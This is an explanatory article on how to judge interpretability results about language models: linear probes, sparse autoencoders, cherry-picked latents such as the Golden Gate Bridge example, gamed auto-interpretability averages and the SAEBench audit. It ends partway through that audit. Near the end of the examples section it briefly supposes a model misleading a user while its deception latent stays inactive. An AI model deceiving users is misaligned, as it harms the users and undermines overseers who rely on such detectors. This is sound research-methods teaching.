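# Judging alignment results: selected examples, misleading scores and missing baselines

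## What a claimed result consists of

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it concerns language models, the systems behind chat assistants. One branch, interpretability, studies the numbers inside these models to try to understand or change what the models are doing. Researchers have proposed many methods for this, and several looked strong in their first paper but weaker when other people compared them with simple alternatives on practical tasks. Judging such a result requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic, most of which can be explained using an example with six data points.

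### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers. Researchers search activations for concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as any reusable unit of information, including units people have no word for. For checking a result, it is more useful to limit concepts to properties people can name, such as harmful intent or the mention of a bridge, because people can then label examples of them.

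Suppose activations had only two entries, and a researcher recorded them for six requests to a chat assistant. The three harmful requests gave (4, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 1), which average (3, 1). The three harmless ones gave (3, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), which average (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the difference-in-means direction, (2, −1). A request's score is found by multiplying its activation by that direction entry by entry and adding the products, so (4, 0) scores 2×4 − 1×0 = 8. The other harmful requests score 4 and 3, and the harmless ones score 5, −2 and −3. A cut-off of 2.5, halfway between the scores of the two averages, catches all the harmful requests and wrongly flags one harmless one.

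A classifier of this form, which multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and applies a cut-off, is called a linear probe. Most researchers use logistic regression, which fits the weights to all the labelled examples instead of taking them from the two averages, and converts the sum into a probability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the fitted direction can separate the groups better where the averages are a poor guide. Fitted weights still could not separate the groups completely in this example, because the harmless request at (3, 1) is exactly at the harmful average. Whatever the weights, it scores higher than at least one harmful request or ties with all of them.

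AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a classifier ranks examples, without requiring a cut-off score. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, three harmful and three harmless requests form nine harmful–harmless pairs. If the harmful request scores higher in seven of them, the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly on the data tested.

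Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and finding them requires no labels. For the six requests, the first component points along roughly (2, −1.1), very close to the difference-in-means direction, but only because harm is the largest source of variation in this tiny set. In a real model, the topic or language of a text might vary more. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such methods cannot find more directions than an activation has entries.

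Steering means editing a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) lists an advantage of linear classifiers for this: a researcher can add the learned direction to an activation or subtract it. Adding (2, −1) to the activation of the harmless request, (0, 2), gives (2, 1), the activation of a harmful one. Researchers still have to test whether the model then treats the request as harmful, because a probe detects a correlation and the model may compute its answer from something else.

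### The sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what somebody chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find concepts without choosing them in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction will match one concept. The idea comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed in the 1990s. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) traces its use on language models to papers from 2021 to 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters. Results critical of SAEs have accumulated since, but the method remains in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trains SAEs with the same basic recipe.

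An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For each entry in its dictionary, called a latent, the encoder computes a number that measures how active the latent is. Much like a probe, it multiplies the activation by a list of weights and adds an offset, then replaces a negative result with zero. The decoder holds one direction per latent. To rebuild the activation, it multiplies each direction by its latent's activity and adds up the results, plus a constant. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B 73,728 latents, 32 for every number in the activation, and set them up so that between 80 and 320 latents were active at a time.

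Training adjusts both halves to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here x is the activation, x̂ the reconstruction, z₁ to zₘ the activities of the m latents, and λ a constant that the researcher picks. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total activity and so pushes most latents to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a small example in which the two terms conflict. With one latent, λ = 1 and the number 1 to reconstruct, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = ½. Perfect reconstruction, at z = 1, gives a loss of 1 instead of 0.75. Several newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the most active latents. Where the penalty remains, researchers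 usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by halving each activity and doubling each direction, without switching off any latents.

Neither term refers to harm, bridges or anything else a person could name. The same goes for the usual measure of how well an SAE rebuilds activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

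where x̄ is the average activation. The value is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than answering with the average every time. Rebuild the six requests from their first principal component alone and the explained variance comes to 0.92, although scoring the requests along that same direction still gives an AUC of 0.78.

The dictionary can't be checked against a list of the concepts the model really uses, because no such list exists. Developers choose the training procedure, and the procedure produces the model's numbers without anyone writing the concepts in. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that brought SAEs to language models, describes the true features in its equations as "unknown". A feature is roughly the model's internal counterpart of a concept, though Sharkey and colleagues concede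 that a satisfying formal definition remains elusive. Models may store concepts as directions, and may store more concepts than an activation has entries, but Barez and colleagues present both hypotheses as unproven.

Even if both hypotheses hold, an SAE may not find the directions the model uses, because different combinations of directions can rebuild the same activation. Take the activation (1, 1) and a dictionary with three directions: east, north and north-east. One unit of east plus one of north rebuilds the activation exactly, and so does 1.41 units of north-east. The sparsity penalty is smaller for north-east, but the model may well have computed with east and north. Barez and colleagues discuss this as the problem of identifiability, which arises when the directions in a dictionary overlap heavily, as they probably do in large language models. Researchers can plant known concepts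 in artificial data and see whether an SAE recovers them, but for a real model they have only indirect evidence.

### Three parts, three faults

That indirect evidence usually consists of some examples, a score and a comparison. All of them can mislead in a paper whose authors did nothing dishonest, and an invented case makes it easier to see how. A team builds Sieve, a new type of SAE with 16,000 latents, trains it on an open chat model and hopes to use it to spot harmful requests. (Every figure for Sieve is made up.)

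The team takes 300 of the 16,000 latents, reads the texts on which each is most active, and prints the twelve clearest cases, including a latent that is active on requests for poisons. A figure has room for about twelve, and teams fill it with clear examples. The fault is that readers then judge all 16,000 latents by twelve that were selected for clarity. The team may correctly describe the examples as illustrative, but that doesn't tell readers how many latents it looked at or how many of those made sense.

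The next part of the result is the score. Sieve reaches an explained variance of 0.86, against 0.81 for an older SAE, and the team reports this because earlier SAE papers did. Explained variance is an intrinsic metric, a score defined by the method's own aims. Here it is a proxy for whether the latents match concepts or help anyone catch harmful requests. The missing 14 per cent could contain most of what the model represents about harm. A concept that appears in one request in a thousand adds little to the total variation, so an SAE can lose it with almost no drop in the score. A second common measure, the auto-interpretability score, has a similar weakness. It measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written description of that latent. A latent that is active on every comma would score very well without helping anyone catch harmful requests.

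The team also tests its latents on a downstream task, meaning one that can be stated without mentioning the method. The task is to sort harmful requests from harmless ones. The best latent has an AUC of 0.91, and the best single neuron, meaning one entry of an activation taken alone, has 0.74. Neurons look like a natural comparison because earlier papers used them. But nobody trains a logistic regression on the same activations, which would have taken a few minutes and reached 0.96. The comparison is missing a baseline, which is a simpler or established method run on the same task. A weak baseline, such as a probe trained on fifty examples and never tuned, does the same damage. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, attributes this to people's natural bias toward putting more effort into their new technique than into "boring"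 competitors. He argues that they end up supporting the weak claim that the method works at all, when the reader wants to know whether it is worth using.

The choice of baseline can change how a score should be read. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which concerns conflicting instructions to a model, the best probe scores 0.97, which looks impressive compared with guessing. A classifier given only surface facts about each prompt comes within 17 points of that score, and the paper counts only those 17 points as the probe's contribution.

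Two other comparisons address different problems. A random control applies the same method to a model, data or components that the researcher has randomized, to find out what score arises by chance. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in kind from the training data, which for Sieve might be harmful requests in a language absent from its training data. None of these repairs can replace another. For example, Sieve's team would learn nothing more about the probe by printing a hundred randomly drawn latents.

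### What the evidence has to support

How much a fault matters depends on the claim. "A Sieve latent can track requests for poisons" is an existence claim, and Nanda accepts a single example for such a claim if the result is trustworthy. Selecting the example does no harm, since the team only has to find one such latent. But the team has to test that latent properly. It should be active on new requests for poisons in varied wording, and inactive on a detective novel that mentions poison.

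"Most Sieve latents track a single concept" is a frequency claim, so it needs a random sample and a stated total; twelve chosen examples are almost no evidence for it. If outside raters find that 60 of 100 randomly drawn latents make sense, the share in the whole dictionary is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. That estimate applies only to this dictionary on this kind of text, and extending it to other models or data takes further samples. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes generalising from a single distribution in its checklist of patterns to look out for. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) grants that generality is no concern if the aim is to describe one important model for its own sake, but points out that the field has larger goals, including finding mechanisms that recur across models.

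Superiority claims ("Sieve detects harmful requests better than the alternatives") require the most evidence. Every method must get the same data and comparable tuning effort, the test examples must be new to all of them, and the gap must exceed the variation between repeated runs. The comparison must also include the strongest alternatives that a practitioner would plausibly use. Sharkey and colleagues rank fair comparison with relevant baselines, on real tasks not chosen to favor the method, highest among their standards of evidence, and they found it relatively uncommon in practice.

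A claim that one method is better than others can be narrow and still valuable. Sieve performs worse than the probe when labelled examples exist, but its team might argue that it is the best choice when there are none. Supporting that claim would require a comparison with principal components, which also need no labels, and the team has not run one. If the abstract reads "Sieve finds latents for harmful requests", readers can't tell which claim the team is making.

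## Ask how the examples were chosen

To judge the examples in a paper, a reader needs to know what pool they came from, how the researchers chose them, and what share of the pool looks as good. Suppose two dictionaries each have one million latents, and 0.1 per cent are striking in the first and 50 per cent in the second. A latent is striking if the texts on which it is most active obviously belong together. If each team prints a figure of twelve striking latents, the two figures will look equally good. Printing more chosen examples wouldn't help readers tell the dictionaries apart, because even the first has 1,000 striking latents, enough to fill more than eighty such figures.

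The pool of possible examples is often larger than it seems. Besides picking latents, researchers pick the texts they search, the layer of the model, the training run and, when they steer, the strength of the edit. A team that tries five strengths on each of 200 latents has 1,000 outputs to choose from.

Readers can use the selection rule to judge how closely the examples are likely to resemble the rest. "The first twelve latents by number" is usually close to a random draw, since the latents in a standard SAE are in no meaningful order. "The latents most active on a prompt about bridges" is a targeted search. Readers can't infer anything about the other latents from "the clearest ones we saw".

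### What a random sample can establish

Estimating the share takes a random sample, which the researchers should draw before looking at any latents. Suppose they draw 30 and all 30 pass inspection. If a share p of the whole dictionary would fail, the chance of drawing 30 without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰. The largest failure rate that still gives this result a 5 per cent chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

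If 30 randomly chosen latents all pass, the failure rate may be as high as about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a dictionary of a million latents, that would be 95,000 failures. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this bound, here 10 per cent. Getting the bound below 1 per cent takes about 300 draws without a failure, and a single failure among the 30 raises it to roughly 15 per cent. Even so, 30 passes out of 30 rule out a dictionary in which only one latent in a thousand makes sense.

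Whether to sample latents or tokens depends on how the latents will be used. A dictionary might have 1,000 latents, of which 900 make sense and are each active on one token in 10,000, while the other 100 are muddled and are each active on one token in 100. A random sample of latents would correctly suggest that 90 per cent make sense. But someone reading the active latents token by token would see, on average, 0.09 sensible latents and one muddled latent per token, so only about 8 per cent of what they read would make sense. For that use, researchers should sample tokens at random and inspect whatever latents are active on them.

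The bound also assumes that the raters judge correctly. A rater who expects a pattern will probably find one, so it helps if raters don't know which sets of texts come from the method and which are random.

### The neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Choosing neurons or latents at random does not help if all the texts come from one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018 (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They sorted 164,246 questions from Quora by the activity of neuron 221, one of 768 in the final layer, and the top questions asked about the meaning of songs. When they used 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia instead, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a sample from online novels, the top sentences described people taking documents, business cards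 or walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Each collection on its own suggests a clear interpretation of the neuron, but the other two contradict it.

The team then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Two annotators rated each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the top sentences for some direction or ten random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the 25 sets from neurons, but also in 82 per cent of the 33 sets from random directions, which nobody would expect to mean anything. They both found one in only 14 per cent of the 29 sets of random sentences. The samples are small (20 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 60 and 93 per cent), but the gap between top sentences and random ones is too large to be chance. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

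This happens mainly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and resemble each other. Those ten also come from a different region in each dataset, since a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its activation alone. The annotators added some error too. One reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

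Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a BERT neuron's activity rose. Within a single dataset, this held for 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron–token pairs. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent, but that is still far more than chance would produce, and they did not conclude that BERT's directions are meaningless. Their main advice was to test an interpretation on several datasets.

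Later researchers responded to the warning with varying success. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the illusion and contrasts hand-picked neurons with an earlier approach that observes every neuron and then selects the meaningful ones. With that approach, readers know which neurons were considered, but they still need to know how many were rejected. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its prompts from at least two parts of The Pile, a large collection of texts from many sources, and studies only neurons that promote one particular next token. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if such a neuron reached its highest activity in only one kind of text.

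### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known chosen example in this field is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. At the time, it was not yet clear whether SAEs would work on a model that large. They trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents (the paper calls them features).

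In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the team had only some 12 million to choose from. The team says it chose the paper's first four examples, including the bridge, because they are easy to interpret, and warns that they don't represent the dictionary as a whole. To find latents for a given subject, the team usually gave the model a prompt on that subject and looked at which latents were most active, with help from labels that a language model had written.

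The paper uses random samples to address what share of latents track a single concept. The team inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand, and used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to explain and score 100 of each. Latents did clearly better on average. This is more evidence about the method than many papers of this kind offer. It supports the claim that the average latent does better than the average neuron, which is weaker than the claim that most latents track a single concept.

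The paper's steering examples come from a wider search. To steer, the researchers fixed a latent's activity at a chosen value for every token and let the model continue. With the bridge latent at ten times its highest observed activity, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Other examples used five times the maximum for a latent on transport infrastructure, three times for one on errors in code, and twenty times for one on hatred and slurs. The researchers report that they usually had to go outside the observed range to get interesting results, and that extreme values, such as a hundred times the maximum, usually produced nonsense. When the strength varies between examples, a reader should ask how many settings the researchers tried for each.

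In *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic then announced a version of the model with the bridge latent turned up, which anyone could talk to for a short time. It would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and its love story was about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called it "a research demonstration only", and Willison (2024), a blogger who had tried it, noted that it seemed to be gone after about 24 hours.

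The demonstration showed that at least one latent in a commercial model has a strong and specific effect on what the model writes. Thousands of conversations with the steered model would provide no evidence about the other 12 million latents. Finding out whether steering works better than a plain instruction in the prompt takes a separate comparison. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not rigorously compared their latents with other steering methods, and wrote that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They did try directions computed from the same few examples they had used to find a latent, but only for "a few case studies of interest". Most of those directions failed to steer the model as expected, though the team said it remained to be seen whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

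### What the strongest examples leave out

Papers on SAEs usually illustrate a latent with the texts that activate it most. For the bridge latent, Templeton and colleagues printed examples from the top 20. Such examples give some idea of the latent's precision, the share of its active cases in which the concept is present, but no information about its recall, the share of the concept's cases in which the latent is active.

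An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose 1,000 passages in a collection of a million mention the bridge. A latent is active on 500 passages, of which 300 mention the bridge and 200 mention other San Francisco landmarks. The top 20 all mention the bridge, so the printed list suggests a precision of 100 per cent. Over all 500 active passages, precision is 300/500, or 60 per cent. Recall is 300/1,000, or 30 per cent. A longer list of the latent's active passages would still omit the other 700 mentions, because its activity on them is zero, and anyone using the latent as an alarm would miss them.

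The two problems need different remedies. Researchers can see the 200 wrong cases by sampling texts from the whole range of activity. Templeton and colleagues divided the range between zero and the maximum into bands and drew random texts from each. They also had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 active cases per latent on a scale from 0 to 3. For all four of their first example latents, the strongest cases matched the interpretation very well and the weaker ones matched it less. The bridge latent, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

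To find the 700 missed cases, researchers have to collect texts that mention the bridge, without consulting the latent, and count how often the latent is active on them. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had more difficulty measuring this rigorously, because it is hard to generate texts about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activity of all latents on every one. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. These results make it unlikely that the bridge latent is another neuron 221, but they don't provide an estimate of recall, because an encyclopedia's opening sentence about the bridge is about as easy a case as there is. The texts the team searched for examples also contained none of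 the formatted conversations Anthropic had used to train Claude as an assistant, so a latent could behave differently in actual use.

A concept may also have no latent at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion latents in use. The borough count is more useful to a reader than another page of examples, because the team chose the list of boroughs before it searched and then reported the misses. A safety team could do the same with a list of dangerous subjects drawn up in advance.

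### From one good prompt to a stated share

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also calls one of its own examples "somewhat cherry-picked". The team gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much switching off each latent changed the model's preference for Sacramento, the right answer, over Albany. The five latents with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like intermediate steps of the reasoning, but the team noted that the result depended on the choice of alternative answer, and that with others the method could bring up latents broadly related to trivia questions or geography. On some other prompts, it found mostly latents for the wording of the input or for the output. The paper is honest about this, but "some" doesn't tell readers how often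 it happened.

The following year, Anthropic followed up the research behind Golden Gate Claude with two papers (linked in Willison, 2025). They introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents influence each other between a prompt and an answer. The researchers reported how often the graphs gave satisfying insight, as a share of the prompts they had tried. Readers can use that share to estimate how often the method will fail on new prompts.

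If researchers choose the prompts and judge for themselves what counts as satisfying, somebody else might get a lower or higher rate. Reporting the rate is still far more useful than showing only successes without saying how many prompts were tried.

### Why selection is hard to detect afterwards

Criticism of the field's evidence predates *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works on the inner structures of neural networks and called the status quo in interpretability research "largely unproductive". They noted that every method that uses a dataset to interpret neurons depends on how diverse the examples are. They wanted more emphasis on diagnostics, debugging, adversaries and benchmarks. Benchmarks and adversaries keep the people who built a method from choosing the cases it is tested on, because a benchmark fixes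 the tasks in advance and an adversary searches for cases that fail.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that readers can detect selection by examining the published examples closely. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed an automated decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned more". Several such explanations are usually true at once. The paper defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the one that ranks first under the provider's own rule.

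One of their examples shows how a provider can hide this. A lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have accepted her if she were a man earning €28,000, which is two changes. It would also have accepted her if she were a year older, with a permanent job and an income of €26,000, which is three. The lender's rule is to prefer the explanation with the fewest changes, but it gives her the second one to conceal the role of gender. When an auditor asks about the rule, the lender says that it minimises the overall distance between the applicant and the alternative. That is a standard measure, and the second explanation has a slightly smaller distance (1.025 against 1.044), so the auditor sees a sensible rule and an explanation that follows it.

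Hinns and colleagues considered auditors with three levels of access, from the full procedure down to the explanation alone, and concluded that the ability to detect selection is extremely limited in practice. In their experiments, ordinary variation between valid explanations often affected the usual quality measures more than selection did. They recommend reproducibility, standardisation and constraints on the procedure over trying to detect selection afterwards.

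Choosing which latents to show poses a similar problem to choosing loan explanations, though the loan result would need checking before anyone applied it to latents. A dictionary contains many presentable latents, and there are several defensible measures of how clear a latent is, so researchers can settle on a measure after seeing which one favors their examples. Unlike the loan applicant, readers of an interpretability paper can draw 30 latents themselves if the model and the SAE are public. Otherwise they depend on the researchers to have fixed the selection rule before looking and to have disclosed it in the paper.

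### When one example is enough

Chosen examples are legitimate evidence that something exists. Templeton and colleagues use their first four latents only for that kind of claim and make stronger claims elsewhere in the paper. In 2024, whether convincing latents could be found in a large commercial model was a real question, and a handful of examples was enough to answer it.

Researchers still have to show that the example is what they say it is, which is harder when they found it by searching through millions of latents. On an average token, up to 300 latents were active in these dictionaries. Someone who enters a single prompt about deception will therefore find a most active latent whether or not the dictionary has one for deception. Even a good candidate can be hard to distinguish from similar latents. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents were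 for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks. The original prompt can't show which of these tracks the bridge, so researchers need to test them on new texts where the competing interpretations predict different activity.

The paper's latent for errors in code shows how to do this. The team first saw it active on a misspelled variable name in Python, which would also fit a latent for Python mistakes or one for typing errors. They then found it active on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled, but inactive on a misspelling in ordinary English. When they steered the model with the latent, turning it up made the model report an error in correct code, and turning it far down made the model predict the output that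 faulty code would have given without the bug. Each test could have ruled out the interpretation, and the team still noted that they had not shown that the latent covers all errors in code.

Several latents in the same paper concern deception, power-seeking and secrecy, and it is easy to read too much into their existence. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model trained on many stories about betrayal will very probably represent betrayal somewhere. They thought the more interesting question was when such latents are active. A deception latent could be active on every novel about a con man and inactive while the model misleads a user, and its strongest examples would not reveal this.

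## Check what the method's own score measures

Nobody can read a million latents, so researchers often have a language model score them, then report the average. Readers tend to take a high average as a sign that the dictionary of latents makes sense, and perhaps that it will be useful. To check this, a researcher can try to design a useless dictionary that scores well, damage part of a good one to see whether the score falls, repeat the measurement to see how much it varies, or compare the scores with performance on a practical task.

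### How a language model grades an explanation

The usual procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read texts with the neuron's activity marked and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then estimated, from the explanation alone, how active the neuron would be on each token of other texts. The neuron's score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activities. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if the explanation doesn't help. Researchers now grade SAE latents in much the same way.

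Bills and colleagues explained about 300,000 neurons, and some 1,700 explanations scored at least 0.8. They took such a score to mean that the explanation covers most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested how well such explanations hold outside that behavior. They drew 300 of the 1,700 explanations at random and collected two sets of sentences for each. One set contained words that GPT-3.5 supplied to fit the explanation. The other contained words that activated the neuron, which the researchers found by searching a large collection of text.

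On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the words that fit its explanation, and the explanation covered 50 per cent of the words on which the neuron was active. The neuron for "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the explanation as a prediction about the neuron. The names swap if the neuron is treated as a detector for a concept, like the bridge latent.

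Much of the gap comes from how the score samples texts. It used ten per neuron, five with the highest activity and five at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score can only reveal this if "2001" turns up in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance is

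1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

so 99.5 per cent of the time the explanation could get a perfect score. An explanation that is too broad is almost never caught, because random texts rarely contain the near misses that would expose it.

Among the 300 explanations, the score also had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to shrink when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Huang and colleagues also counted any activity above zero, so even a faint response to an unrelated word was an error. Their result shows that the score doesn't help in choosing among the highest-scoring explanations, but an explanation scoring 0.9 could still be better than one scoring 0.1.

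They then tested whether the model uses these neurons in the way the explanations suggest. Suppose a neuron represents years, and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". Giving the neuron the value it takes when the text mentions 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues tried such swaps on groups of neurons that GPT-4 had scored highly for a concept. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Neurons selected for being active on the right words and inactive on others had far more effect, so selecting by GPT-4's score missed groups that mattered. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that part of the problem is treating neurons one at a time.

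Some current versions of the procedure ask the grader only whether a latent is active on a text, and report the share of correct answers. Many show texts from the whole range of activity to the explaining model, not just the top of it. Both kinds still include few near misses.

### A dictionary that games the average

Even if every latent's grade were accurate, the average grade could be misleading. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an SAE that would have a very high average grade but be nearly useless. Most of its latents would each respond to one rare word pair, and the rest would pass the activation through almost unchanged.

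Suppose the SAE has 65,536 latents and works on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. It can use 2,304 latents to copy those numbers, one each. An encoder cannot output a negative number, but it can add a large offset to each entry, and the decoder's constant can subtract it again. These latents are then active on every token, and the reconstruction is nearly perfect. Nobody could describe what they respond to, so each gets a grade of 0. The other 63,232 latents are active on one word pair each. They are easy to describe and get a grade of 1. The plain average is

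63,232 / 65,536 ≈ 0.96

Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each grade by the latent's frequency, meaning the share of tokens on which it is active. Suppose each word-pair latent is active on one token in 100,000. Together they contribute 63,232 / 100,000 ≈ 0.63 active latents per token, against 2,304 from the copying latents. The weighted average is therefore

0.63 / (2,304 + 0.63) ≈ 0.0003

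The weighted average is closer to what someone sees when reading a text latent by latent, because it resembles a random sample of tokens rather than a random sample of latents, as the unweighted average does.

A sparsity count would also reveal the problem with this SAE, which has more than 2,300 latents active per token, where a standard SAE for the same model might have 125. But the count would not reveal a milder version of the problem. Suppose 60 latents are always active and impossible to describe, while the other 65,476 are clear and each active on about one token in 1,600, which adds 40 per token. The total of 100 active latents is ordinary, and the plain average is 0.999, but the weighted average is 0.4.

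SAEs tend to develop in this direction. Many newer designs control the number of active latents instead of their total activity. Averaged over tokens, that number equals the dictionary size times its latents' mean frequency, so training can leave some latents active nearly all the time if others are active less often. Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and found that more frequently active latents tended to get lower grades. The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern across SAE designs, but the weighted averages fell for nearly all designs as more latents were active at a time.

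They also tried a training penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. It removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse, while the weighted grades stayed the same or improved. They were still unsure whether this made the SAE better. Frequent latents might mean something that nobody has identified yet, and training might have split each muddled latent into several rarer ones that are just as muddled. If a latent that is active on half of all tokens is split into fifty that are each active on one in a hundred, the squared penalty falls by a factor of fifty. The weighted average would not improve, because the fifty equally muddled latents have the same total frequency as the original.

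*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026), the newest proposal for evaluating SAEs, weights each latent by its dominance, which is its share of all SAE activity on a token. Frequency and dominance can differ widely. If two latents are always active, one at 0.1 and the other at 9.9, they are equally frequent, but the second has 99 per cent of their combined dominance. Across dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequent latents accounted for a median of 7.8 per cent of the activity on a token, and for more than 30 per cent in some SAEs. If every latent in a dictionary of 16,000 contributed equally, ten would account for 0.06 per cent.

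Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and report that the most dominant latents are systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate each other, which matches what Smith and colleagues found for frequency. They also point out that random sampling makes explanations of rare latents hard to grade. If a latent is active on 0.01 per cent of tokens and the grader gets 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them activate it. Any explanation that leads the grader to answer "inactive" every time would then look perfect.

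The proposal's broader aim is to derive the scores from a stated purpose. Zhang and Wang argue that latents serving as the basic units of an explanation should not duplicate each other, should cover all the relevant concepts, should each stand for one concept, should all be in use, and should be active only a few at a time. The second and third requirements refer to a list of concepts that nobody has for a real model. For the third, they use a language model's grades instead, and they acknowledge that the result depends on the texts and on the models that write and grade the explanations. They also call the five requirements necessary but not sufficient for explaining what causes a model's behavior, so a good result on all five would not establish that steering with the latents works.

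### The audit of SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and developers use it to decide which of two designs is better. In May 2026, one of the people who built it published an audit: Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its evaluations. Besides auto-interpretability, they are:

- Sparse probing, which trains a classifier that may use only a few latents. The original uses 5 datasets. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes the classifier more carefully.
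- RAVEL, which edits latents to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and checks whether other facts about it stay the same.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which trains a classifier on data where two properties always coincide, for example profession and gender. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
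- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which removes the latents that matter most for recognizing one profession, and measures how much more this damages the classifier for that profession than the classifiers for others.

Chanin's first test was to run every evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The SAE didn't change, so any variation was noise. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the gap is significant at the 95 per cent level:

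smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the multiplier when s is estimated from five runs. The table gives the results for an SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

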